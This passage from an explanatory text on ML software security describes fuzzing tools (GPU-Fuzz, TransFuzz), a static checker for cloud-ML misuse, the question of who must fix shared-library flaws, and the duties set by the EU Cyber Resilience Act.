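Other bugs appear only with unusual combinations of settings. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, wrote down the rules that connect these settings. For a filter in a convolutional network, the output width is

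(W + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1)/S + 1,

where W is the input width, P the padding, D the spacing within the filter, K the filter width and S the step. With W = 128, P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, this gives 126. A solver looks for valid but extreme combinations, and the tool runs them on a graphics processor under a memory checker. It found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of these caused no visible error. At the gate, an attacker can't choose these settings, because the program always passes on pictures of the same size. A service that lets users choose the size or upload their own models is more exposed.

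Silent bugs, which produce a wrong result without a memory error, are harder to find because the tester needs to know the right result. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model to read old bug reports, find functions that do similar jobs, and write a test with an expected result for each function. Their tool, TransFuzz, found 79 new bugs, 12 of which received CVE numbers. Of the 31 silent bugs, 74 per cent had existed for more than three years. The common test of comparing results from an ordinary processor and a graphics processor would have missed 96 per cent of the 31.

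Static checks examine an application's source code without running it. *MLmisFinder* (Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) checks for seven ways programmers misuse cloud services for machine learning. None is an attack, and only one concerns how the program interprets a result. The diary application described earlier made that mistake, which the tool reports if the code uses one value but ignores another that it needs.

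In 107 projects that people had also checked by hand, 96.7 per cent of the tool's reports were correct, and it found 97 per cent of the mistakes. These averages overstate how well it works, because its most frequent finding, a lack of monitoring for changes in the data, appeared in 98 per cent of a larger set of 817 projects, so a tool that reported it for every project would also score well. The tool found only 76.2 per cent of the cases of misread results, partly because its rules can miss checks spread over several lines. It also can't tell whether a programmer monitors the data outside the code. Its rules would not detect that the gate opens for a false ambulance, because the code does what the programmer intended.

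### Who has to fix a shared library?

Stevens and colleagues raised this question about Malheur and libarchive, and also asked whether OpenCV's developers should accept a slower library in order to handle bad files that application programmers failed to filter out. Malheur's developer published a fix for corrupt archives on 6 March 2016, and libarchive's developers repaired their library on 1 May. Malheur's users would have waited eight weeks longer if its developer had left the problem to the library. vLLM's developers also released a repaired version of their application, although the overflow was in FFmpeg.

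European law now puts the main duty on whoever sells the finished product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to take care when choosing components made by others, including free open-source libraries. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must deal with it in its own product, report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Volunteers who publish a library without commercial intent don't have these duties. As adopted, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. It covers products on the EU market, so it would apply to a company that sells parking gates, but generally not to a car park operator that writes the program for its own use.
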